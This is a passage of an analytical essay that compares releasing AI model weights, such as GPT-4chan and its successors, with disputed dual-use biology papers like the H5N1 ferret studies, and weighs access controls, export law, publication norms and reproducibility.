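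Hugging Face's current content policy is dated April 2025. ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, last captured it in October 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, restricted content may include anything "promoting discrimination or hate speech", and the company can remove such content or suspend the user's account. The wording leaves unclear whether a model promotes hate speech if its developer offers it for research, so Hugging Face would have to use its own judgement if someone uploaded GPT-4chan today.

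Even Hugging Face's clearer rules do not keep prohibited models off the site. Its policy forbids sexual content made without the consent of the people shown. But in July 2026 OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026) reported that seven of the nine image-editing tools the group AI Forensics tested on the site produced fake nude images without any need to bypass safeguards.

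Developers have also continued to publish models trained on 4chan. In *GPT4chan Series Release*, the developer v2ray announced two, with 8 billion and 24 billion weights. The developer left /pol/ out of the training data, said the models were for research only and asked users to moderate the output before posting it. The 24-billion-weight model's card includes joke terms of service that require users to donate their souls. The weights were still listed on Hugging Face in spring 2026.

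Yotsuba's developer, who did use /pol/ posts, took more care. The developer gives the weights only to researchers, institutions and safety teams that can prove they are legitimate, and decides on each request separately. The terms forbid users from posting the output publicly or showing it to anyone who has not agreed to see it. People without the weights can try the model on the developer's website.

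## Biology papers that raised the same question

Since 2001 biologists have argued in public over a handful of papers that some people thought no journal should print. Most of these arguments began after the researchers had finished the work and written it up, so the remaining question was who would read it. The longest dispute, over two papers on bird flu, is the most relevant to model weights because the people involved tried to publish part of the work and restrict the rest, and failed.

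### Five shorter disputes

The Australian mousepox paper of 2001 caused alarm because mousepox is related to smallpox. The altered virus killed mice that had been vaccinated against the ordinary virus, and *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) describes the fear that the same change would let smallpox evade its vaccine. Some critics thought the information only endangered society. Another group at the same institution thought that anyone could have predicted the result and that the researchers should never have attempted the experiment. This is an objection more to doing the work than to publishing it, since experts learn little from a predictable result.

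The Australian government judged that publishing was safer, largely because another team might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising what it would do. Some experts later thought the paper had helped the security field, because it showed that a vaccine alone might not be enough against smallpox and prompted work on drugs.

A year later the journal Science published a paper by US scientists who had spent three years building live poliovirus from chemically made genetic material. The work suggested that a virus eradicated in nature might still return. Enemark (2017), in *Influenza Virus Research and Eu Export Regulations*, reports that some critics called the findings scientifically uninteresting, while others warned that someone would misuse them. One US congressman introduced a resolution accusing the journal of publishing a blueprint for terrorists. The journal's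 editor, Donald Kennedy, replied that ignoring unpleasant realities had never been fruitful in science or public policy, though he agreed that scientists needed to keep discussing publication and security.

In 2005 Science and Nature each published a paper on the 1918 influenza virus, which killed around 50 million people. Together the papers revealed the genetic traits that had made the virus so deadly, and critics feared that terrorists would use them to recreate it. An opinion article in the New York Times called the published genome "essentially the design of a weapon of mass destruction". The US government, which had funded the research, sent both papers to the newly formed NSABB. The board concluded that the journals should publish them openly. Kennedy said that the chance of helping to prevent another pandemic far outweighed the risk. Science printed an editorial on responsible publication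 alongside its paper.

The other dispute of 2005 was over a paper by Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford University. It used a mathematical model of a botulinum toxin attack on the US milk supply to estimate how many people the attack might poison and which precautions would help. A senior official at the Department of Health and Human Services called the paper a road map for terrorists and asked the National Academy of Sciences not to publish it in its journal. The academy delayed the paper for several weeks, met government representatives and then published it. Its president, Bruce Alberts, argued in an accompanying editorial that the important facts were already easy to find and that the analysis would help people defend the food supply.

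In 2018 a Canadian team reported in PLOS ONE that it had built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from chemically made DNA. The team said it wanted a safer smallpox vaccine. Critics answered that the world already had adequate vaccines and that the paper would make it easier to recreate smallpox itself. The journal's committee for dual-use research decided that the benefits outweighed the risks.

### The bird flu experiments

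The H5N1 strain of bird flu rarely infects people, but it has killed more than half of those with a confirmed infection. Enemark points out that the true death rate is probably much lower, because mild cases tend to go uncounted. The virus did not spread easily from person to person, but health officials worried that it might evolve to do so.

Two teams with funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) investigated whether H5N1 influenza could spread through the air between mammals, which some respected virologists had believed was impossible. Ron Fouchier led one team at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin. Working separately and by different methods, both teams produced viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists commonly use to study how influenza might spread between people.

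Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011. According to The Trench's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research*, he told the audience that his team had "mutated the hell out of H5N1", and the speech drew the attention of counter-terrorism officials on both sides of the Atlantic. He submitted his paper to Science, and Kawaoka submitted his to Nature.

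Several bodies had already checked that Fouchier's laboratory was safe. Tweede Kamer's *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012), a letter from the Dutch health minister to parliament, explains that the Dutch safety assessment had not considered whether the experiment was desirable or whether the results should be published. The question of publication therefore arose only once a manuscript existed.

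In October the government asked the NSABB for advice. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* reports that couriers brought the manuscripts to eight board members, with instructions to destroy them after the review. The other members soon joined the review, and the board spent five and a half weeks on the papers.

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) concluded that the journals should publish the general findings of the H5N1 research but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (20 December 2011) reported that the board also wanted the papers to say more about the purpose of the research and the precautions in the laboratories. HHS passed this advice to the authors and editors, who were free to reject it because the board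 had no legal power over what journals print.

The board had never before recommended removing details from a paper. Its recommendation was unanimous and applied to both papers, although Kawaoka's virus was not highly pathogenic.

Fouchier and Kawaoka reluctantly agreed to shorten their papers but still thought the full versions should be published. Fouchier wanted laboratories in affected countries to know which mutations to look for, so that governments could quickly stop an outbreak. He and two colleagues also argued that the methods for making similar viruses were already in print. Enemark is unconvinced, because a paper gathers scattered information into one clear account, so the reader needs much less time and skill. Kurenkov made nearly the same reply when Kilcher said that GPT-4chan added nothing new.

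### Nobody could choose the readers

The board planned for influenza researchers and health officials with a legitimate need to receive the details privately, and the editors of both journals made their cooperation depend on this. Alberts, who by then edited Science, said that many influenza researchers needed the details to protect the public. The US government promised to set up a secure system for sharing them.

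Such a system needs someone to decide who qualifies. Kenneth Berns, a member of the board, wrote in *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2014) that no authority was both able and willing to do it. One laboratory was in the Netherlands, the funding came from the United States, and the journals had readers worldwide. A US agency could have drawn up a list of approved scientists, but a health ministry in Asia would probably not have accepted being left off it.

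The worry was practical as well as diplomatic, because scientists depend on countries with infected poultry for samples of the virus. In 2011 governments had agreed a framework for sharing samples and the benefits of research, and the World Health Organization (WHO) warned that December that the new research could undermine it. Enemark adds that a government that hides such methods from other states might arouse suspicion that it is developing a weapon.

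Export law then made private sharing even harder. WGBH's *Bird flu studies mired in export control law limbo* (2012) explains that basic research is normally exempt from export controls only while scientists share it openly. When the two teams agreed to limit access, they lost the exemption and became subject to both US and Dutch controls. They could no longer freely send the details to colleagues abroad. Even the NSABB needed export licences when it met to reconsider its advice.

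In February 2012 the WHO convened 22 experts in Geneva, who recommended that the journals publish both papers in full after a delay. They concluded that nobody could quickly devise a system for limited sharing, according to *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012), a news article from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. Paul Keim, the NSABB's acting chair, and Anthony Fauci, who directed the NIH's infectious disease institute, attended but did not support full publication.

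Restricting access was much easier for GPT-4chan than for the H5N1 papers. Hugging Face already stored the model file and ran the user accounts, so it could add access controls within days and let the model's owner decide who could download it. The board recommended restricting access to the H5N1 papers before anyone had agreed to build or run a system for doing so.

### The second vote

The NSABB met again in closed session on 29 and 30 March 2012, after Kawaoka and Fouchier had revised their manuscripts. The members questioned both men in person, heard unpublished data about the virus in the field, and received a classified security briefing. They voted unanimously in favor of publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 votes to 6 in favor of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's.

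The majority gave its reasons in NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012). The revised papers did not seem to give anyone the immediate means to cause harm, because the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air between ferrets. Knowing the mutations might help health officials track the virus, assess its risk and choose strains for vaccines. The majority also feared that other countries would become less willing to cooperate if the United States appeared to withhold useful health information.

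The twelve asked Fouchier for some scientific clarifications and said he should not add information that would allow someone to make a virus with both dangerous properties. They may have meant a finding that he had described to the board but left out of the manuscript. Michael Osterholm, one of the six who voted against publication, mentioned such a finding in a letter that leaked in April, but he declined to tell CIDRAP whether it was the same one.

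The six members in the minority concluded that Fouchier's manuscript would directly enable misuse in the near term. They thought his altered viruses spread through the air and seemed as pathogenic as the original strain. They were less worried about Kawaoka's paper because he had used less virulent strains.

The minority also doubted that the benefits would come soon. Viruses in nature might evolve differently from those in the laboratory, in which case the published mutations could distract health officials from more important ones. Existing surveillance was also too weak to detect a highly transmissible virus before it had spread. Keim had expressed the same doubt earlier and added that the available vaccines and drugs were not good enough to stop a pandemic.

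Much of the disagreement over risk concerned how deadly the altered virus was. Fouchier had clarified that it killed ferrets only when researchers put it directly into their airways, not when they caught it through the air. The original virus behaved the same way. The majority could take this as evidence that the airborne virus was less dangerous than they had thought, while the minority could point out that it was no less deadly than its parent, which was known to kill people. Both readings fit the results, and no one could ethically test the virus on humans.

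### What changed the board's mind

After the meeting, NSABB (2012) said that additional information had changed its calculation of risk and benefit. It did not say how much weight it gave each piece of information.

The clarifications to Fouchier's paper clearly mattered. In February the Dutch health minister still told parliament that the altered virus remained highly pathogenic, and CIDRAP's *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* (2012) quotes Alberts promising that the final version would state plainly that the virus had not killed ferrets that caught it through the air. But the clarifications cannot explain the whole reversal. The board already knew that Kawaoka's virus was not highly pathogenic when it recommended withholding details of his paper, and in March it unanimously dropped that recommendation too.

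The new field data could explain why the board changed its position on both papers. Kawaoka told CIDRAP that his team had shown how close the circulating viruses were to acquiring the relevant property. If the dangerous mutations might soon appear in nature, there was a stronger case for telling the people who monitor poultry and patients what to look for. Some of the data were unpublished, so outsiders could not judge at the time whether the data justified the board's confidence.

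The security briefing is harder to assess because its contents were classified. The board and the NIH both said they had taken security information into account. Members may have been reassured about terrorists' abilities, or simply no more alarmed than before. The board did not cite the briefing among its main reasons.

The lack of a system for restricted access probably mattered more than the board's list of reasons suggests. NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) says that the board asked about such a system at the March meeting and learned that the government had not yet found one. It describes the choices as "binary", meaning open publication or a severe restriction such as classification. In December, members could vote to withhold the details from the public on the understanding that health officials would still get them. By March,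 they had good reason to think that health officials would not get them either.

The majority still urged the government to quickly create a system for controlled access, because it expected other findings that would be too dangerous to publish widely. The minority agreed, but did not accept the lack of such a system as a reason to publish Fouchier's paper in full.

In his letter, Osterholm accused NIH officials of choosing the agenda and speakers to get the board to reverse itself, and he complained that the decision only "kicked the can down the road to the next manuscript". The NIH replied in CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* (2012) that it had designed the agenda to give the revised papers the most rigorous scientific review. The article discloses that Osterholm directed the centre that publishes CIDRAP. His complaint about the speakers does not show that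 the new evidence was wrong, but the NIH had paid for both studies and had an obvious interest in the outcome.

The most plausible explanation is that the new information made full publication look safer and more useful, while the failure to arrange private sharing made the alternative look worse. The board later wrote that its divided vote showed how much such assessments depend on "informed but subjective judgments".

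On 20 April the NIH's director, Francis Collins, announced that he and the health secretary accepted the board's advice on both papers. Kawaoka's appeared in Nature on 2 May. Fouchier still needed his government's permission to publish his.

### The Dutch export licence

The US debate about Fouchier's project surprised the Dutch government. Many Dutch officials wanted to block the paper, but they had no law written for that purpose. In *Gain-of-Function Debate* (2015), Koos van der Bruggen, a political scientist who had worked on biosecurity for the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences, explains that an export licence seemed to be the only instrument available.

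The European Union requires a licence to export certain dual-use goods and technology. Its list includes highly pathogenic H5 influenza viruses, and "technology" includes the information needed to produce a listed item. The Dutch government reasoned that emailing the manuscript to Science, a US journal, would export that technology. Nobody in Europe had applied the rule to a scientific paper before. Fouchier faced up to six years in prison or a fine of €78,000 if he sent the paper without a licence.

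He first said he would submit it anyway. After a closed meeting of officials, scientists and security experts in The Hague, he applied under protest, and the government granted the licence on 27 April. The minister responsible, Henk Bleker, said he had weighed freedom of research, health and safety, and had considered the NSABB's favourable advice. The government did not publish a detailed account of how it had balanced these concerns.

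Fouchier's paper appeared on 22 June, seven weeks after Kawaoka's. The European Society for Virology's *ESV letter on Gain of function GOF research in Virology* (2015) attributes the gap to the licence. The licence is probably only part of the explanation, because *Science* had said in March that Fouchier's paper needed more peer review and editing.

Erasmus Medical Center challenged the licence requirement even though it had received the licence. Its lawyer relied on the EU regulation's exemptions for information already in the public domain and for basic scientific research. In September 2013 a district court in Haarlem rejected both arguments. It found that Fouchier had gone beyond known methods by identifying and describing the necessary genetic changes, and it noted that Science was unlikely to have wanted the paper if it contained nothing new. By this reasoning, few papers that a leading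 journal accepts could qualify as already public.

The court also decided that making an airborne virus was a practical goal and therefore not basic research. It said individual researchers could not decide this for themselves, because states have a duty to prevent the spread of biological weapons. Van der Bruggen told The Trench that Fouchier had not been very consistent. Fouchier had told the court that his research was basic, but on other occasions he had said its purpose was to prevent or treat bird flu.

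In 2015 an appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling on procedural grounds. It held that Erasmus had suffered no damage, because it had applied for a licence and received one, so the Haarlem court should never have decided the case. The judges did not say whether the research was basic or whether the government had been entitled to demand a licence. A scientist who wanted an answer would have to go to court before applying for a licence or after being refused one.

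After this ruling, Fouchier no longer had a judgment against him, but the government continued to apply its rules. *Vragen van het lid Ziengs (VVD) aan de Minister van Volksgezondheid, Welzijn* (Ziengs and Schippers, 2015), a parliamentary question with the health minister's reply, confirms that the government thought the ruling left the licensing system intact. The minister said that researchers still had to check whether they needed a licence before publishing.

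The law is also poorly suited to publication. Van der Bruggen observed that a paper in a Dutch journal would not formally need a licence, although people worldwide might read it within minutes. The government might have asked for one anyway, and neither court addressed the point. Enemark's main objection is that under the law the government could only allow the whole paper or block it. This left the Dutch officials at the same impasse as the NSABB.

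### Most of the disputed papers appeared in full

Journals eventually published all the papers described here, and the H5N1 papers appeared with their methods. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* (Musunuri, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2021) adds another example, a study of the bird flu strain H7N1 that journal editors and reviewers also approved. Objections usually led to delays and added explanation. For example, the academy printed an editorial with the milk paper, and the NSABB asked Fouchier and Kawaoka to describe their safety measures. Such additions may reassure readers and show other laboratories how to work safely, but they don't stop anyone from misusing the methods.

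In 2014 the Journal of Infectious Diseases withheld genetic sequences from two papers on a botulinum toxin, and Musunuri and colleagues mention another journal that had rejected manuscripts on smallpox and anthrax for security reasons. Berns writes that editors have several times persuaded authors to remove or change details. Most of those changes never caused public controversy.

A list of famous disputes exaggerates how often hazardous work is published. A scientist who decides not to write up a result leaves no paper to argue about, and editors usually reject papers in private. Lewis and colleagues mention stories of researchers who destroyed their virus stocks after a surprising and potentially hazardous result. Nobody knows how many such cases there are, because they don't appear in the published record.

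A rejected paper can still be published. Berns notes that an author can take the manuscript from journal to journal until one agrees to publish it unchanged. Other hazardous papers may have appeared without dispute because no editor noticed the risk. Musunuri and colleagues found that only a minority of life-science journals had written policies for assessing it.

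## How far a set of weights resembles a biology paper

Journals eventually published the disputed biology papers, but no laboratory could have mailed the viruses to every reader who wanted them. Publication norms apply to the papers, while laws control who may hold the viruses. In the United States, for example, a laboratory must register with the Federal Select Agent Program before keeping certain dangerous pathogens and get approval before sending them elsewhere. The history of biology publishing is a good guide for AI developers if a model's weights resemble the paper, but the rules on possession and transfer are more relevant if they resemble the virus.

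### A description and a working tool

A reader needs a laboratory, materials and practice to use the knowledge in a biology paper. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) counts unwritten laboratory skill, or "tacit knowledge", among the main historical safeguards against catastrophic misuse. A reader learns nothing from a set of weights, but someone who downloaded GPT-4chan could generate abuse without understanding how the model worked.

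*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) places ways of sharing an AI capability on a scale from a vague description of the achievement to source code, trained models and tutorials. The more a developer shares, the less skill and computing power others need to reproduce the capability. A biology paper with full methods belongs around the middle of this scale, and an open-weight release is close to the most open end.

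The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects scientific papers as speech, but American lawyers disagree about whether it also protects model weights. Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that weights are mainly instructions to a machine. He contrasts them with the encryption program that Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student, wanted to publish in the 1990s. A federal appeals court sided with Bernstein because programmers read source code to exchange ideas. Even a skilled engineer cannot read a model's weights this way. The court later withdrew its opinion and the government settled, but other courts still cite the opinion's reasoning.

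One could compare weights to the raw output of a seismograph, which is scientific data even though nobody can read it unaided. Rozenshtein answers that people mainly use weights to make a computer do something. This is true of most users, but researchers who study a model's internal calculations do treat its weights as data. Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, disagrees with Rozenshtein and wants courts to apply their most demanding test to regulations on language models. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled and recommends that any licensing system for weights protect speech regardless.

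Weights are also a more complete tool for some harms than for others. Abusive text can hurt someone as soon as they read it, so a user with a hateful model needs only an audience to harass people. Someone who wants to build a biological weapon still has to obtain materials and do the laboratory work after getting a model's advice, so for them the weights are closer to a paper.

### A training recipe and a redacted methods section

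A developer can explain how it trained a model but withhold the weights. This resembles a journal printing a finding without the methods, as the NSABB initially recommended for the bird flu papers. A biologist who reads the redacted paper knows that the result is possible but has to rediscover the steps, whereas another AI developer knows the steps and has to pay for the computing power.

Withholding weights can give little protection when training is cheap, as GPT-2 shows. In February 2019 OpenAI described the model and released a small version, but withheld the larger weights, the training code and key parts of the dataset. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) reports that two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that a malicious person could easily do the same. Students could not afford to replicate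 a leading model today, but a large company or a state could.

Fine-tuning a model costs much less than training one from scratch. Kilcher made GPT-4chan by fine-tuning a public model on a public dataset, so a description of his method would have given a competent programmer most of what the released weights provided.

Withholding the training data would be closer to redacting a paper's methods section. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and Hanke, 2026) proposes five levels of control for pathogen data, based on how much each type would contribute to dangerous capabilities in a model. Unpublished experimental results are harder for a rich developer to buy than more computing power.

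### Downloaded weights and a mailed strain

Downloading a model's weights is similar to receiving a virus strain. A laboratory can grow more of the strain without having to make it first, and someone with the weights can copy them without paying to train the model. In both cases the sender has little control over what the recipient does next.

A laboratory mails a strain to a named recipient, whom it can check first, but an open-weight release has no named recipients. Mailing a strain is more like gated access, such as the Yotsuba developer's practice of deciding on each request separately. Biologists do not offer dangerous strains to anonymous strangers, so biology provides no real precedent for an unrestricted release. A virus strain is more dangerous in another respect, because if it escapes it can spread from person to person without anyone's help, while weights on a disk do nothing until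 someone runs them.

Rules on possession also depend on being able to name the restricted item. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (PLOS Computational Biology, 2025), Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues accept that lists of pathogens are useful for law enforcement and export controls on whole organisms. A list of models would go out of date much faster, because anyone can fine-tune a listed model and rename the result. Officials would therefore have to test what a model can do.

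Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can work only at certain chokepoints. They would also have to take effect before publication.

### A hosted chatbot and a supervised laboratory

A client can pay a laboratory to run an experiment on a virus and receive the results without handling the virus. The staff can ask what the work is for, refuse it or stop halfway. The provider of a hosted chatbot has similar powers. Brundage and colleagues call this arrangement "central access licensing". They suggest the provider could forbid malicious use in its terms and limit how quickly customers can make requests, so that large-scale abuse would cost more.

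Letting people query a model without releasing its weights also has drawbacks. Well-intentioned researchers lose access to the weights along with everyone else, and a few companies gain more power. Some users might also reconstruct the model by sending it many questions and recording the answers, whereas a laboratory's client cannot grow a virus from a table of results.

Chatbot use is also supervised less closely than laboratory orders. Laboratory staff can read every order, but a chatbot provider with millions of users has to rely mostly on automatic filters. The two services are starting to overlap in cloud laboratories, where researchers send instructions to automated equipment over the internet. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* recommends that when an AI agent orders genetic material from such a laboratory, a separate AI overseer should screen the sequence first.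 Nobody can insert a check like this between a downloaded model and its user.

### Many small harms or one catastrophe

Suppose releasing a model adds a million abusive messages a year to the internet, and publishing a biology paper adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of an epidemic that would kill a million people. The paper's expected toll is 100 deaths, but in 9,999 cases out of 10,000 nobody dies and the decision to publish looks sensible.

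This difference affects how much people can learn from experience. Abuse from a popular chatbot shows up within weeks, and its developer can count the complaints before deciding whether to publish a larger version. Ten years without an incident after a pathogen paper would barely help anyone tell whether the risk was 1 in 10,000 or zero. Biologists therefore have good reason to judge hazardous work in advance. A developer of a merely offensive model has a better case for trial and error, although the trial harms the people the model insults and the developer cannot recall the weights if it goes badly.

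The system biologists built for dual-use research of concern (DURC) covers only large-scale threats, so it also leaves out small harms. A million abusive messages might drive a minority group off a website, but reviewers looking for a catastrophe would probably not count this.

### Defences after publication

When someone finds a flaw in a program, its maker can often write a correction within weeks and send it to users automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast such flaws with viruses that have no vaccine, such as HIV, and with AI misuse that exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals once used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which a software update can't correct.

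Hate speech is an intermediate case. A large social media company can protect all its users at once by installing a filter, which is much easier than vaccinating a population. But a small forum may have no filter, and the tools that Dinan and colleagues tested missed many unsafe messages. Access to the weights can help defenders build better detectors, but it can also help attackers, who can generate many messages and post only those that a detector misses. Grover is a model that writes fake news. When its developers removed the articles their detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect.

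### Who controls publication and who pays

A biologist usually has to persuade an editor and several reviewers before a journal publishes a paper. An AI company can upload its weights without outside approval, and the hosting website typically reviews them afterwards, if at all. Governments have mostly left this arrangement in place. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes reports that the US government has exempted American open-weight models from its voluntary safety review of new frontier models. Webster notes that Xi Jinping, in a July 2026 speech, called for both openness in AI and "security and controllability". The Chinese government has not yet decided how to balance the two.

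Funding is another difference, because governments pay for much of biology and can attach conditions to their grants, while companies pay for most large models themselves. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023) acknowledges this as a serious weakness in its proposal to extend the DURC rules to AI.

### Models that can help with biology or hacking

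Model weights resemble a hazardous biology paper much more closely when the model can give substantial help with the same hazardous work. Such a model could be worse than a paper in one respect, because it can answer questions. It can explain an unclear step or suggest why an experiment failed, and so supply some of the practical knowledge that a novice lacks.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that publishing the weights of a model with expert-level ability in virology would be irresponsible, because it could let people without expertise engineer catastrophic weapons. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents perform biological tasks, proposes a more selective approach. Developers would suppress every model's ability to evade the screening of orders for genetic material, but could offer other abilities, such as operating laboratory robots, in tiers.

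Specialised biological models, which design proteins or analyse genetic sequences, are often already public. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) assessed 57 leading tools and found that 61.5% of those it classified as potentially dangerous were fully open source. Most developers of biological models come from a research culture that expects people to share code and weights, so the norm of openness is strong where the comparison with a biology paper fits best.

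A model can be a more complete tool for cyberattacks than for biological ones, since the attacker needs no laboratory. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in this area, according to Hedlin. Defenders can use that time to find and fix flaws, which is more feasible than developing a vaccine in the same period, though they still have to persuade everyone to install the fixes.

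### Earlier comparisons and their critics

An analogy can be useful even between things that are not very alike. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that scholars often compare AI with nuclear technology for purposes that do not depend on similarity. Brundage and colleagues used biology in roughly this way. They called the gain-of-function debate a model of "the kind of discussion we see as healthy and necessary", and asked whether researchers in especially risky areas of AI should assess the dangers before publishing. They did not claim that the two fields should reach the same answers.

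Their example is less encouraging than they suggest, because the NSABB's discussion of Fouchier's paper ended in a divided vote and left the question of controlled access unresolved. They note that other groups reproduce many new AI algorithms within days or weeks, so withholding one may not delay its spread for long. They also warn that biology restricts very few publications, and that if AI researchers restricted many, the field would need new institutions to protect everyone affected.

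Crootof (2019), a law professor, went further in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* and suggested that AI researchers borrow from the norms of the life sciences, nuclear research and cryptography. She listed factors to weigh, including who might suffer, how likely, lasting and reversible the harm would be, and what benefits people would lose if the work stayed private. She also asked whether victims could trace an injury to its source, which is a useful addition to the biologists' criteria because people harassed by an anonymous bot usually can't.

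Crootof worried that companies would exaggerate a danger to justify keeping a profitable product secret. She wanted them to explain what the system can do and why they are withholding it, so that others could criticise weak reasons. A dispute in July 2026 shows the limits of such explanations. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on them. Masnick (2026) replied on the technology blog Techdirt that the company wanted to ban everything that made open-weights models good. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it has an obvious interest in the outcome, but readers still have to judge its safety argument on its merits.

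The main objection to Crootof's list is that it gives no method for weighing the factors. It also does not specify whether the researchers, their institution, an independent board or a government should decide. Biologists had not settled this either, so AI researchers who borrow their norms will face the same disagreement.

Grinbaum and Adomaitis made the most literal comparison. They rewrote the seven kinds of experiment that the NSABB uses to identify DURC so that they applied to language models. Making a pathogen more harmful became helping people produce disinformation, deepfakes or cyberattacks. Defeating immunity became outpacing countermeasures such as fact-checking tools and watermarks (hidden marks that identify machine-written text). Making a pathogen easier to spread became disguising malicious code or language. They concluded that research on powerful language models should count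 as DURC. This would not prohibit the research, but developers would have to test their models and publish the results. They also valued the label as a political signal that the technology matters.

Grinbaum and Adomaitis considered the objection that pathogens usually exist in nature while people make AI systems, and replied that the altered bird flu viruses had not existed in nature either. This is a fair answer, but a bigger problem is that their categories are too broad. A scientist can measure whether a virus evades a vaccine, whereas nearly any fluent language model could help someone write disinformation. The NSABB meant to pick out a small part of biology, and the rewritten criteria would cover most of the AI industry. Grinbaum and Adomaitis also concede that biologists found terms like "credible" and "plausible" hard to apply, and that the rules could obstruct the online publication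 of models and burden less established research teams.

Pannu and colleagues drew a narrower comparison, between dual-use experiments and AI models that work with biological data. They took two lessons from biology. Evaluators should test for dangerous capabilities, such as making a pathogen more transmissible, rather than rely on a list of named pathogens, which would miss new threats. They should start with capabilities that could lead to a pandemic, because a toxin, however deadly, does not spread by itself. Developers would set thresholds in advance and decide what to do if a model crossed one. At the time, researchers had validated only one of the AI capabilities on the paper's illustrative list, the design of viral variants that can evade immunity.

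This is the strongest comparison, since the models can do some of what the experiments do. It is also hard to put into practice. To find out whether a model's dangerous design works, someone would have to make it in a laboratory, which would create the risk the test is meant to prevent. Evaluators can use harmless substitutes, but these may not predict how the real design would behave. Pannu and colleagues also deliberately put the worst biological harms first, so their method offers almost no help to a developer whose chatbot produces only hateful text.

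## The argument from reproducibility

Kilcher said he had posted GPT-4chan so that other people could reproduce his results. Researchers who don't want to provoke anyone often give the same reason for publishing weights. The argument is that science requires that other people can check a result, and nobody can check a result about a model without having the model, so a developer who publishes findings about a model should publish its weights too.

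Few scientists would dispute the first premise. Whether the second is true depends on what kind of check people want to make, and the conclusion follows only if everyone should be able to make that check.

### Rerunning, retraining and confirming

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, distinguishes two kinds of check. A result is reproducible if an independent group can get it with the original team's own materials, and replicable if the group can get it with materials it has developed itself. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, adopt these definitions but admit that research on commercial models fits neither very well. For a decision about weights, it helps to separate three things that people might do:

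- *Rerunning* means giving the same inputs to the same model and comparing the results.
- *Retraining* means building the model again from its published recipe and then testing it.
- *Confirming* means looking for the same effect in a different model.

Researchers could use all of these methods to check Kilcher's claim that 4chan posts had made his model more truthful. They could download GPT-4chan and repeat the test, or fine-tune GPT-J on the same public posts. Yotsuba's lower score is evidence against 4chan posts making models more truthful in general. Repeating the test on GPT-4chan could not have provided that evidence, but it is the only way to check whether Kilcher reported his own score correctly.

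Only rerunning an experiment requires the original weights, and a hosted copy is enough if the test uses only the model's replies and the copy stays the same. Retraining the model requires the data, the code and enough computing power. Two students built their own GPT-2 this way while OpenAI was withholding the larger versions. The retrained model will not be identical because training involves randomness, so a small difference in results may be due to chance. Confirming a finding requires little more than a clear description of the test.

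Some claims don't require replication. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) accepts closed models for existence proofs, which show only that a system can do something. A genuine record of a chatbot's abusive replies is enough to show that it can produce them, but someone has to run the model to find out how often it does.

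### When the provider keeps the model

Dinan and colleagues noted that Google's experiments with Meena were hard to reproduce because the company withheld the model. Providers now let the public use most of their leading closed models, so outsiders can at least try to rerun a study. But providers also retire old models, often soon after researchers have published results about them.

*Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in medicine. The researchers searched the abstracts of biomedical papers for named language models and looked up the release and retirement dates of the 50 most common. Of the 8,931 mentions they found in 5,242 papers, 77.7% were of commercial closed models. In 42% of all mentions, the provider had already retired the model when the paper appeared or was due to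 do so within two years. The median time from publication to retirement was 538 days. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 was available for 16 months, and a third of the papers that used it came out after it was retired.

Wolfrath and colleagues treated open-weight models as having no retirement date, so the contrast between open and closed models is partly a result of their method. Open models can also become hard to get, as the researcher who was locked out of GPT-4chan discovered. Retiring a model prevents anyone from rerunning a study that used it, but does not make the study's findings false.

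The interval can be much shorter. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) audits its own experiments, which used 15 models through a hosting service between 30 May and 11 June 2026. By 17 August the service had withdrawn ten of them, including models from DeepSeek and Zhipu (Z.ai), two companies that publish weights. A researcher who uses an open model through someone else's service can therefore lose access to it just as quickly, although the weights may still be available elsewhere.

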